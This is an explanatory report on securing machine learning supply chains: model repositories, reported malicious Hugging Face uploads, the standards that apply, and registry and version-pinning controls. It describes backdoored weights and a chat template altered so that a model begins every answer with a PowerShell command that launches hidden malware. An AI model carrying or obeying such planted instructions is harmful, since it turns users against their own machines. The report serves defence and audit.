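# Supply Chain Security Standards for Machine Learning Components and the Gaps in Auditing Them

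## What machine learning components are and how they are attacked

Supply chain security for machine learning means making sure that the parts an organisation builds into an AI system are the ones it meant to use, and that nobody has tampered with them on the way. Most organisations download a model that somebody else trained, adjust it with data that may also come from outside, and run it with free code libraries that outsiders maintain. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating this material, describes the machine learning supply chain as the operations from data collection through training and evaluation to a deployed service. An attacker who alters something early in that sequence can affect everyone further along it.

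Ordinary software has faced supply chain attacks for years. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network product, and the updates opened backdoors in thousands of companies and the US government (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 Google white paper). *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that openly shared models now have a supply chain problem too, and that attackers have already exploited parts of it. For instance, an attacker might swap a model for malware, or a publisher might train a model on poisoned data.

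### The parts of an AI system

An ML component (some authors write "ML artifact") is anything that goes into a machine learning system. These are the main ones:

| Component | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, in files that can reach hundreds of gigabytes |
| Configuration | A small text file that tells the loading software how to build the model, and sometimes which code to use |
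| Tokenizer | The part that cuts text into the numbered pieces a language model reads |
| Chat template | A short program that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Loading code | Program files that accompany some models and build them or prepare their inputs |
| Datasets | The examples from which a model learns, or on which developers test it |
| Code libraries | General software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, that trains and runs models |

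On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, a publisher keeps many of these components together in a repository, a folder with a version history. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists model files, configuration files and tokenizer files among the usual contents. Many repositories also have a model card, a written description of the model's purpose, training data and limitations. Ngo, writing for the industry group SAFECode, also counts hardware, programming tools and notebooks (documents that mix code with its results, where data scientists do much of their work) as components.

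Downloading a model usually means downloading a folder. The weights take up nearly all the space, but the small files around them also affect what the model does in use. The chat template is easy to overlook. The runtime, the software that runs the model, passes the conversation through the template before every reply, as Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The template can add text that the user never sees in the chat window.

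### From publisher to production

A model's publisher gathers datasets, picks a training library and often starts from an older model to save money. After training, the publisher saves the weights in a serialization format, which lets other software rebuild the model. One common choice is pickle, Python's general format, which can run code when a file is loaded. The publisher may also quantize the model, rounding its weights to less precise numbers so that it fits on smaller machines. The publisher then uploads the files to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish.

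Other people now make their own versions of models. One of the malicious repositories that Düzgün found was named "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF", under an account called Mir2k. Huihui is a publisher of edited models, Qwen is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, "abliterated" is hobbyists' slang for a model with its refusals removed, and GGUF is a file format for running language models on one's own computer. The name suggests that at least three parties handled the model between training and download, but it proves nothing about any of them because the uploader typed it.

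The insurer's data scientist finds a model by name and enters a line or two of code. A library downloads the files into a cache folder on a laptop or shared server and loads them. The data scientist then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on the insurer's own letters) and saves a new set of files. Engineers put those into production, where a serving platform copies them onto new machines whenever it needs more capacity. There are few checks at this last step. Some producers sign their models, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing a signature check when the serving platform downloads a model is still manual work.

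Each time someone fine-tunes, converts or quantizes a model, the result is a different file. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore want developers to record provenance at every such step, meaning where a component came from and what somebody did to it.

In the slides for their paper, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted a standard diagram of attacks on open-source software to show where this route can be attacked. They replaced "build" with "train" and "package" with "model", and found that all eight points of attack still applied. An attacker can make an unauthorised change to the source material, break into the place that stores it, or get the publisher to train from an altered copy. The attacker can also compromise a library that the publisher depends on, or the training process. The remaining points are the upload of a modified model, the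 hub, and the consumer's use of a compromised model. Researchers had already studied poisoned training data at length, and the paper's contribution was to show real and potential attacks at many of the other points.

Attackers also target the hub itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that an attack powered by an AI agent had hit it (Fadilpašić, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, 2026). An intruder would still have to reach the stored models and change them unnoticed to harm the people who download them.

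### How much people share

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories when Düzgün scanned it on 26 November 2026. The company had reported more than 2 million for 2025. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the user base at more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

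Most of these models have few users. Erfan and colleagues collected records of 2,942,466 models and found that only 97,940, about one in thirty, had more than 100 downloads. Few people have had the chance to notice any problem with the rest.

Counts of dangerous models on the hub vary with what they include. The security firm Protect AI, which scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models by May 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Düzgün reported five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. That search covered one format and counted only plainly malicious models, whereas a suspicious file may only reflect carelessness. Neither number is a good estimate of how many malicious models the hub holds.

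### Four kinds of attack

Defenders mainly need to know where an attack does its harm. If it harms the computer that loads the component, as any malware might, restricted accounts and blocked network connections help. These measures do nothing about a model that runs normally on an uncompromised machine but gives wrong answers.

Some attacks use code that runs when a model is loaded. This code harms the computer, often before the model has produced any output. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loading software to a program that steals credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That attack works only if the user has enabled the option to run a repository's own code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes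 three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, even without that option enabled.

Attackers can alter a model's weights to make it misbehave. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance issued jointly by Australia and seven partner countries, distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse overall from poisoning that biases it on particular kinds of data. It also describes the backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. With a backdoor, the insurer's model might sort every letter correctly except those that contain a certain phrase.

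An attacker can also use *a false or hijacked name*, by imitating a trusted publisher or taking over its account. The harm can fall on either the user's computer or the model's behavior, because the name is only a means of delivery. The security firm HiddenLayer describes an example in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, and its loading script installed software that steals data from Windows machines.

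A compromised library usually harms the computer it runs on, since it has all the permissions of the person using it. It can also harm the model. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes harmless-looking code, planted through an ordinary library compromise, that targets the model itself.

An attack on a computer can depend on the model's behaviour. The account Mir2k hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of two model files, beyond the point where any runtime reads, so loading the files did nothing unusual. On 26 November 2026 the account rewrote both chat templates to include a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack and start the hidden program. A check only for code that runs on loading would miss this attack.

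### Why a model is harder to check than a program

The most obvious difference is size. A file of several hundred gigabytes is slow to copy, scan or fingerprint, so people are tempted to skip these steps.

An expert with enough patience can take a compiled program apart and work out what it does. Chaudhuri and colleagues hold that nobody can do this with a model's weights, because there are too many of them and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase may therefore survive extensive testing.

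A model also has no source code from which a user could easily rebuild it. A sceptical user of an open-source program can compile it and, if the project supports reproducible builds, compare the result with the published file. To do the same for a model, the user would need the full training data, the training code and enough computing time, and publishers often withhold the data. Even then, the result might not match. According to the Google paper, training tends to take place on specialised hardware, in improvised steps that no central script records. Users can only establish who made the file and whether it has changed since, and test it as well as they can.

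### Digests, signatures, bills of materials and audits

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. In late November 2026, the German news site KIberblick checked whether one of the malicious files Düzgün had described was also on Ollama, another service that distributes models. It requested only the manifest, a short list of a model's files and their digests, and found an exact match without downloading the model, as it reported in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A digest can show that two files are the same, but not whether a file is safe.

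A signature ties a file to an identity. The publisher's software computes the file's digest and signs it with a secret key, so anyone can confirm that the key's holder vouched for that exact file. This assurance covers only the signed files, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and configuration open to change.

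A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the parts in a software product. When a flaw is found in a library, a company with good SBOMs can look up which of its products use that library. Ngo points out that an ordinary SBOM may omit training data, weights and configuration. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the list to cover them.

A control is a rule or technical measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a requirement to load models only from the company's own store or a firewall setting that blocks the public hub. An audit is an examination of whether controls exist and work, done by someone who does not operate them. A written policy is evidence that the insurer decided on a rule, but to find out whether anyone followed it, the auditor needs something like a record of what the insurer's machines downloaded.

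### The four criteria

Advice on securing ML components commonly recommends four controls. A curated registry is an organisation's own store of approved model versions, which staff download from instead of the public hub. Weight verification compares digests and signatures before a model loads, to catch swapped or damaged files. Format rules ban files that can run code when opened, in favour of formats that hold only data. Zero-trust isolation assumes that a component's location does not make it trustworthy, so an unfamiliar model runs in a closed-off environment with access only to the files, networks and passwords its task requires.

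These controls protect the computer better than they protect the model's behaviour. If a genuine publisher's model contains a backdoor introduced during training, its name is correct, its digest and signature match, and its format may be safe. Isolation limits what the model can access, but the model can still sort the insurer's letters into the wrong pile. Of the four controls, only the checks before approval into the registry might catch the backdoor, and only if someone tests the phrase that triggers it.

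## The standards and guidance that set the criteria

The four controls come from government advice, industry papers, technical standards and a few laws. As of December 2026, the documents that describe the controls in any detail are voluntary, and the laws that carry fines mostly let companies choose their controls. Legislation seldom specifies whether an insurer must refuse pickle files or check a signature before loading a model, so the insurer usually has to set the rule itself or write it into a contract.

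### The joint guidance of March 2026

The broadest official advice is the joint guidance from Australia and seven partner countries: Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It expands an earlier Australian publication. The main additions concern risk management, quarantining data and testing model performance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

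In the text NCSC-NZ published, the agencies divide the supply chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. They list a "key question" beside each risk. Four of these concern models, including "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" and "How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware?" The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* says the material should inform what organisations ask and require of their vendors. The questions are good openers for that conversation, but the agencies set no standard for an acceptable answer, so a vendor could answer the one about malware with a signed scan report or with a reassuring paragraph.

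In two sentences on registries, the agencies say that organisations should keep a registry "of specific model versions that have been verified, tested, and approved for use", and should verify and test each new version before approving it. The word "specific" matters because approving a model by name would also admit any version its publisher uploads later. The agencies don't say who approves a model, which tests it has to pass, or whether the organisation should block downloads from anywhere else, so a spreadsheet of approved models would arguably be enough, even if every laptop could still download others from the public hub.

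The joint guidance recommends file formats that cannot execute code or that hold only weights, along with "immutable graph formats", which store a fixed description of the model's calculations. It also recommends safe loading settings, which make a library read the weights and reject anything else. The agencies think these measures rarely have serious drawbacks and want organisations to use them "where possible", but they do not ban pickle. A company could follow the advice and keep all its pickle files, for example by using PyTorch's weights-only setting, which reads them in a restricted way.

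The agencies suggest verifying both datasets and models with checksums, hashes and digital signatures. They also warn that these checks cannot detect changes made before publication.

The agencies' quarantine advice applies only to data. They recommend that an organisation put outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, run automated tests for malicious content and poisoning, and move the data inside once it meets a basic level of security. For models, they recommend validation at retrieval and treating everything from the web as untrusted, but not quarantine, which is odd because they warn about malicious code in model files in the same document. Their general advice to give software minimal permissions and segment networks partly makes up for the omission. A careful reader would apply the quarantine advice to models too, but an auditor could not cite the guidance as asking for this.

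The agencies also recommend pruning a model (removing some of its weights), compressing it or fine-tuning it, because this can break up malware hidden in the weights, though it often reduces performance somewhat. The altered file no longer matches the publisher's digest or signature, so an organisation that also follows the advice to verify models has to verify the original first, then record a new digest for the altered copy and keep the two linked.

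The joint guidance is more concrete about contracts. It suggests terms that restrict a vendor's use of the customer's data for training, keep that data in a separate cloud environment, set continuity requirements, divide responsibilities and grant audit rights. It also recommends that organisations require bills of materials and make suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The audit rights matter most for checking the vendor's other promises, because without them the customer sees only what the vendor chooses to show.

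None of this guidance is binding. The agencies tell organisations to prioritise measures according to their own risk assessment, and a disclaimer describes the text as general material, not legal advice. They recommend security tools such as model scanners, but warn that the tools' effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and that users should assess it themselves before relying on them. That would be hard for an insurer with a small security team. The agencies also cite research from 2025 in which malicious model files reached popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks.

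The guidance links most of its risks to codes in the 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December, so anyone who builds an audit checklist on the codes should note which edition they used.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's paper

The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, approved *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* on 12 June 2025. The paper divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and its wording is often stricter than that of the government agencies.

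File formats are the clearest case. Section 3.1.3 calls for "strict policies prohibiting unsafe serialization formats throughout the application supply chain" and names pickle as the main unsafe format. Its list of safe alternatives is less reliable because it includes SavedModel, a format from Google's TensorFlow library that stores operations as well as numbers, and some TensorFlow operations can read and write files. A company that copied the list into its policy would block pickle files, which can run the widest range of code, but would still allow SavedModel files, which can run a narrower range.

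The coalition wants organisations to check signatures after training, before deployment and continuously while the model runs. This includes a company's own models, which the coalition says are dangerous to assume inherently safe. An employee with access to the storage could alter the weights and leave little trace. The coalition would also keep any model without proper provenance records out of production, and it recommends SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, for those records. It does not specify how often "continuous" checks should run, which matters for very large files.

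The paper comes close to recommending a registry. Under Section 3.2.4.1, companies running their own hardware should keep all verified artifacts in a secured "Repository of Artifacts", which resembles a curated registry. A few pages later, the same phrase refers to a place for security documentation and suppliers' audit reports. The paper doesn't require staff to obtain their models from either repository.

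The guidance covers isolation piecemeal. For notebooks and scripts from outside, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends code review and "secure execution environments". It also describes what it calls API profiling, in which developers record which functions of the machine learning framework a model normally calls during training and validation, and later treat unfamiliar calls as a warning. If the insurer's letter-sorting model tried to open a network connection, the profile would flag it. Developers can do this monitoring in a sandbox, or closed-off environment.

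### NIST's published profile

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts NIST's general framework for secure software to AI models. NIST produced it in response to an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST still names it as a source on the page for its newer AI controls, which was last updated in October 2026.

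The profile suits comparison because NIST graded its contents. Each task has a high, medium or low priority. Within a task, R marks something an organisation should do, and C marks something it should consider doing.

Under PW.4.4, a high-priority task, organisations should verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model, dataset or configuration they acquire before using it. They should also scan and test it for malicious content. Under PS.2.1, a medium-priority task, publishers should supply hashes or signatures for a model and its components. Buyers can hardly verify what they acquire without these.

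The profile gives file formats much lower priority. The only item on them, PW.6.1.C1, suggests that organisations consider secure ways of saving models, and it falls under a low-priority task. The low rating may have little to do with pickle itself, because NIST rates whole tasks and this one concerns the features of compilers and other build tools. Even so, someone working through the profile in order of priority would reach the item on formats near the end.

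Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating development environments from one another (task PO.5.1), but they only ask organisations to "consider" the more specific step of isolating execution environments. Under the same task, they recommend protecting model registries with minimal permissions and monitoring changes to the models inside. They assume that an organisation has a registry and never tell it to set one up.

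The profile covers developing models and integrating them into software, but not deployment or operation, so it doesn't address what a serving platform should check when it copies a model to a new machine. NIST also describes it as a starting point, "not a checklist", which organisations should adapt to their own risks. Its use outside government is voluntary. It still helps auditors by recommending that organisations document the parts of a model that their secure development practices cannot cover, which gives the auditor a list of known gaps from the people most likely to know them.

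### NIST's unfinished profile and overlays

NIST has two newer projects under way. In a preliminary draft of one, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applied the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. They want organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. For the security of AI systems themselves, though, six of the first nine supply chain entries say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. For some of these entries, they explain that AI makes suppliers more important but doesn't change the methods for managing them. That may well be right for contracts and incident plans, but it gives little help to someone deciding how to handle a model file.

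Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. In November, the project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". Although the profile is voluntary, the consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that regulators and others may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

The second project is closer to what auditors need. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use for their own systems. An overlay adapts part of that catalogue to a particular situation. In an annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) listed controls it might include, and several correspond to the criteria discussed here:

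- SI-07 covers the integrity of software and information.
- SR-04 and SR-11 cover provenance and the authenticity of components.
- SC-39 covers process isolation, which keeps running programs apart.
- SI-10(05) restricts a system's inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.

The last of these concerns the information that a system takes in, although it sounds like a format rule for models. NIST would have to extend it explicitly before an auditor could apply it to a model file.

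The outline scheduled public drafts of the first two volumes for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series for 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Older publications keep their original names, so anyone searching for current NIST guidance has to try both sets of terms.

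### The European standard and EU law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard is based on a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its thirteen principles run from design to disposal, and it uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim conformity. Following the standard is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

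Four of the principles concern the supply chain. Principle 5 requires organisations to keep an inventory of their AI assets and have tools to authenticate them and control their versions. Principle 6 requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical barriers between them. Under Principle 7, an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add other safeguards. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. Principle 8 requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. The principles contain no rule on serialization formats.

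Requiring a written justification is sensible. Data scientists will sometimes need a model from an obscure publisher, and this rule lets them use one while leaving a document that an auditor can request.

The EU's AI Act has legal force, but for a narrower set of systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. It does not prescribe signatures, registries or formats. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. A system that prices life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk, while an insurer's tool for sorting letters probably would not be, even if both used the same downloaded model.

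The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing, so a company needs to confirm which date applies to its system. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure behind them. This helps downstream users only indirectly, because it does not cover the copy that an insurer downloads.

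The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must take due care when they integrate third-party components, including free and open-source ones, and must draw up a software bill of materials. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. The Act covers a vendor that sells insurance claims software containing a model, but generally not an insurer that builds the same tool for its own staff, because the insurer places no product on the market.

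The Act is also unclear about how much of a model it covers. It defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. Loading scripts clearly fit that definition, but a file containing only numbers might not.

### The US defence authorisation act for 2026

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to create a department-wide policy on the security of AI and machine learning systems. The policy must address several threats, including model serialization attacks, model tampering and supply chain attacks. Statutes rarely name an attack as specific as serialization, but the section leaves the method of addressing it to the department, so a ban on pickle would be only one way to comply.

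Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and officials must build this framework into defence procurement rules. The requirements bind suppliers only through their contracts, so they do not apply to a company that sells nothing to the department.

### The documents compared

For entries marked "required" in the table, the ETSI standard applies to anyone who claims conformity with it, while the laws apply to anyone within their scope. The table omits the two unfinished NIST projects because their text may still change.

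| Document | Curated registry | Weight verification | Format rules | Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint guidance, NCSC-NZ (voluntary) | Recommended ("Model verification and provenance") | Recommended (same heading) | Recommended "where possible" ("Secure file formats") | Recommended for data ("Quarantine and testing") |
| Coalition for Secure AI (voluntary) | Recommended, loosely (3.2.4.1) | Recommended (3.2.2) | Recommended, as a ban (3.1.3) | Recommended for outside code (3.2.3) |
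| SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues (voluntary outside government) | Not mentioned as a duty; protection of existing registries recommended (PO.5.1) | Recommended (PW.4.4, PS.2.1) | Recommended only as something to consider (PW.6.1) | Recommended for development environments (PO.5.1) |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary standard) | Inventory and version control required (Principle 5) | Publication of hashes required (Principle 8) | Not mentioned | Required for development and tuning (Principle 6) |
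| EU AI Act (law, high-risk systems) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; measures against model poisoning required where appropriate (Article 15) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (law, products) | Not mentioned | Protection of programs' integrity required in general terms (Annex I) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2026 (law, defence department) | Left to the department | Policy on tampering required (section 1512) | Policy on serialization attacks required (section 1512) | Left to the department |

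The more precisely a document describes a control, the less power anyone has to enforce it. The coalition wants to ban pickle but can't penalize anyone for using it, while the AI Act carries heavy fines but doesn't name any of the four controls. Laws can reasonably be written this way because formats and tools change faster than statutes. However, a company, its auditor and its regulator can then each interpret the requirements of Article 15 differently.

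Verification has the strongest support, since all four voluntary documents recommend it in some form. Support for isolation is weakest because the documents apply it to different things. One isolates incoming data, another isolates third-party scripts, and the other two isolate development environments. None of them clearly recommends loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment before giving it access to anything valuable, though this would limit the damage from a malicious file that all other checks missed.

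Even a clear recommendation can be hard to audit. If the insurer uses a pickle file and the guidance says to avoid them "where possible", the auditor has to argue about whether the insurer could have avoided it. The insurer can prevent that argument by turning the advice into its own rule. It might let staff load only safetensors files (a format that holds numbers and a short description of them) unless the security team approves an exception in writing, which expires after ninety days. An auditor can test that rule by comparing the files on the insurer's machines with the approvals on record.

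Contracts are the other way to make voluntary advice binding. They work for vendors that want the insurer's business, but not for most of what data scientists download. People who upload models to a public hub typically disclaim all warranties in the licence and grant users no audit rights, so the only enforceable rules for those models are the ones the organisation imposes on itself.

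## Curated registries and the approval of models

Requiring a curated registry is the main rule of this kind that an organisation can set for itself. The joint guidance doesn't say how a model gets into one, so companies either devise their own procedure or adopt a vendor's. *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025), written for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, describes one such procedure. A data scientist fills in a request form, an automated process scans the model, and a model that passes goes into storage the company trusts.

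The public hub can't serve as that trusted store because it accepts almost anything. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Such a model may contain no malware and still be a bad choice for answering an insurer's customers.

### From request to registry

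Suppose the insurer's data scientist wants a new model for sorting letters. The request should name the account, the repository and the version, and explain what the model will do and which data it will handle. The reviewer must then confirm that the account belongs to the publisher. The safest way is to start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub. Starting from the repository is risky because a fake one can link to the real publisher's documents.

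Next, a separate machine downloads the files into quarantine. This machine needs a connection to the hub but should have no customer data, passwords for internal systems or route into the office network. It should save the whole repository without loading anything, and record the version and the digest of every file. If it saves only the weights, the data scientist's software will later fetch an unchecked tokenizer and chat template from the hub.

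Reviewers can start with the checks that take the least effort. Within minutes, a reviewer can see whether the repository contains the files listed in its description, whether their formats are allowed, and whether any of them are programs that somebody needs to read. Running a model scanner takes longer and misses some attacks. Loading the model on an isolated machine and testing it on real letters is worthwhile only after these checks.

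In Pearcy's workflow, a model that passes the scan goes straight into storage, and people look only at the ones that fail. This is fast, but it makes the registry only as reliable as the scanner. Pearcy calls the models that pass "threat-free", but a scan cannot establish that, because a backdoored model can consist entirely of ordinary numbers in a safe format.

Approval should cover one exact version for one stated use. A model that sorts letters well may be unsuitable to price policies. The approval record lists the approver, the version, the digests, the check results and a review date. Each update from the publisher needs a new request, though the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed.

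The insurer then copies the files into the registry. They must be the same files it checked in quarantine, because a fresh download might differ. Data scientists can read the registry, but only the intake process can add to it. Pearcy suggests using cloud storage, an internal repository or a product such as MLflow. Products like MLflow are often called model registries, but teams mostly use them to track models they trained themselves. The software usually stores whatever a user uploads, so buying it does not by itself give the insurer a curated registry.

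The last step is to block direct downloads from the hub. Pearcy mentions this in one sentence, as a way to make the request form mandatory. It deserves more attention, because without the block the registry is only one of several places to get a model, and usually the least convenient.

### How a proxy enforces the rule

Companies usually enforce the block with a proxy, a server that fetches files on behalf of other machines. When a data scientist's code requests a model by name, a setting on the machine sends the request to the proxy instead of to Hugging Face. The proxy returns an approved copy if there is one and otherwise rejects the request, ideally with a link to the request form. The company's firewall blocks Hugging Face for every machine except the proxy and the quarantine machine, so a data scientist who removes the setting still can't reach it. Because all requests go through the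 proxy, its log also shows who requested which model and when.

A proxy enforces approval only if it refuses requests for models that are not in its store. Many companies instead set theirs up as a cache, which looks the same on a network diagram. When someone requests a new model, the cache fetches it from the hub, keeps a copy and passes it on. This saves bandwidth and helps when the hub is down, but anyone using the proxy can still load any model on the hub with one line of code.

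The firewall rule also has to cover more than one web address, because Hugging Face delivers large files from separate download servers, and sites such as Ollama, ModelScope and Kaggle offer many of the same models. Cloud platforms are harder to control because a model can reach them without crossing the insurer's firewall. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a customer of Google's Vertex AI platform can choose a Hugging Face model and deploy it in a few steps. That download goes from Hugging Face to Google, so the insurer would have to restrict it in its cloud account settings.

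### Why a version needs pinning

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and model name. Code that specifies only these loads the newest files on the repository's main branch. A branch is a label that the publisher moves forward with each update, so the same line of code can later load a different model. Publishers can also attach tags such as "v1.0", but they can move these too.

Pinning means asking for one fixed version. Each saved state of a repository has a commit identifier, a long string computed from the contents and their history, so changing any file produces a new identifier. Unit 42 recommends that developers put the identifier in the `revision` setting of the command that loads the model. A digest identifies the exact contents of a single file, and it still works after someone has moved the file off the hub. The registry should record both, because the commit identifier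 shows where a model came from and the digest shows whether the insurer's copy has changed.

Düzgün found, for example, that the account behind the Mir2k models added the malicious instruction to their chat templates only after publishing them. A company that had pinned the earlier version would not have received the instruction, but would already have had the hidden program.

Pinning a model does not pin the loading code that its configuration file can refer to in a different repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, has a separate setting for that code, `code_revision`, which is easy to overlook. A pinned program can also download something new each time it runs. Keeping complete local copies and blocking internet access deals with both problems. A pinned model also stops receiving fixes, so somebody has to watch for new versions and decide when to start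 another review.

### Incidents that a registry should stop

The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found on 7 May 2026 was then the top trending repository on Hugging Face. It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. Its description copied OpenAI's almost exactly, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to run a script. An account called anthfu had uploaded six other repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April, one of them named DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

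The identity check at the request stage would have caught this attack, because the account was called Open-OSS and OpenAI publishes under its own name. Later steps might have missed it. The script printed fake training output and fetched its real instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without changing the repository. The attack also worked only on Windows. On a Linux quarantine machine it would have failed without an error message, and a reviewer who only ran the script would have seen what looked like a normal model loader. A reviewer who read the script might have become suspicious, because a function that supposedly verified checksums turned off a security check and started PowerShell.

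*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports a campaign that began in September 2026 and imitated small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. One repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 of these by 28 October. It contained no working model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and disguised it as a Linux system process. The script ran if the user had allowed the repository's code to run, and Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag it.

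Here too, the account name should have been enough for a reviewer to reject the request, since Alibaba's team publishes Qwen models under the name Qwen. If the reviewer missed that, the list of files would probably have been enough. A block on direct downloads would have helped most, because the attackers were after servers with graphics processors, where an administrator might load a tiny model just to test the installation, and few people would think to fill in a request form for that. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, so a company's list of known bad accounts would have been out of date from the start.

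Checking a model's account name doesn't help if someone else has taken over the name. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anybody can register the same name and upload a different model under the old title. In 2025, Unit 42 researchers looked through the Hugging Face models offered on Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and found several whose authors' accounts had been deleted. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them. On Vertex AI, the model ran in a dedicated container with limited access.

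This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed the code afterwards, so there are no victims or download counts to report. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it stops customers from deploying them.

Some victims of such an attack would get a warning, because if an author deletes the account, the model disappears and software that depends on it breaks. But if the author first transfers the model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the software keeps working. An attacker who then registers the old name overrides the redirect, and users start receiving the attacker's model without any interruption. Pinning the model to a specific commit protects users in both cases,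 because the attacker's repository does not contain that commit and the download fails. An internal copy is better still, because the insurer's software keeps running.

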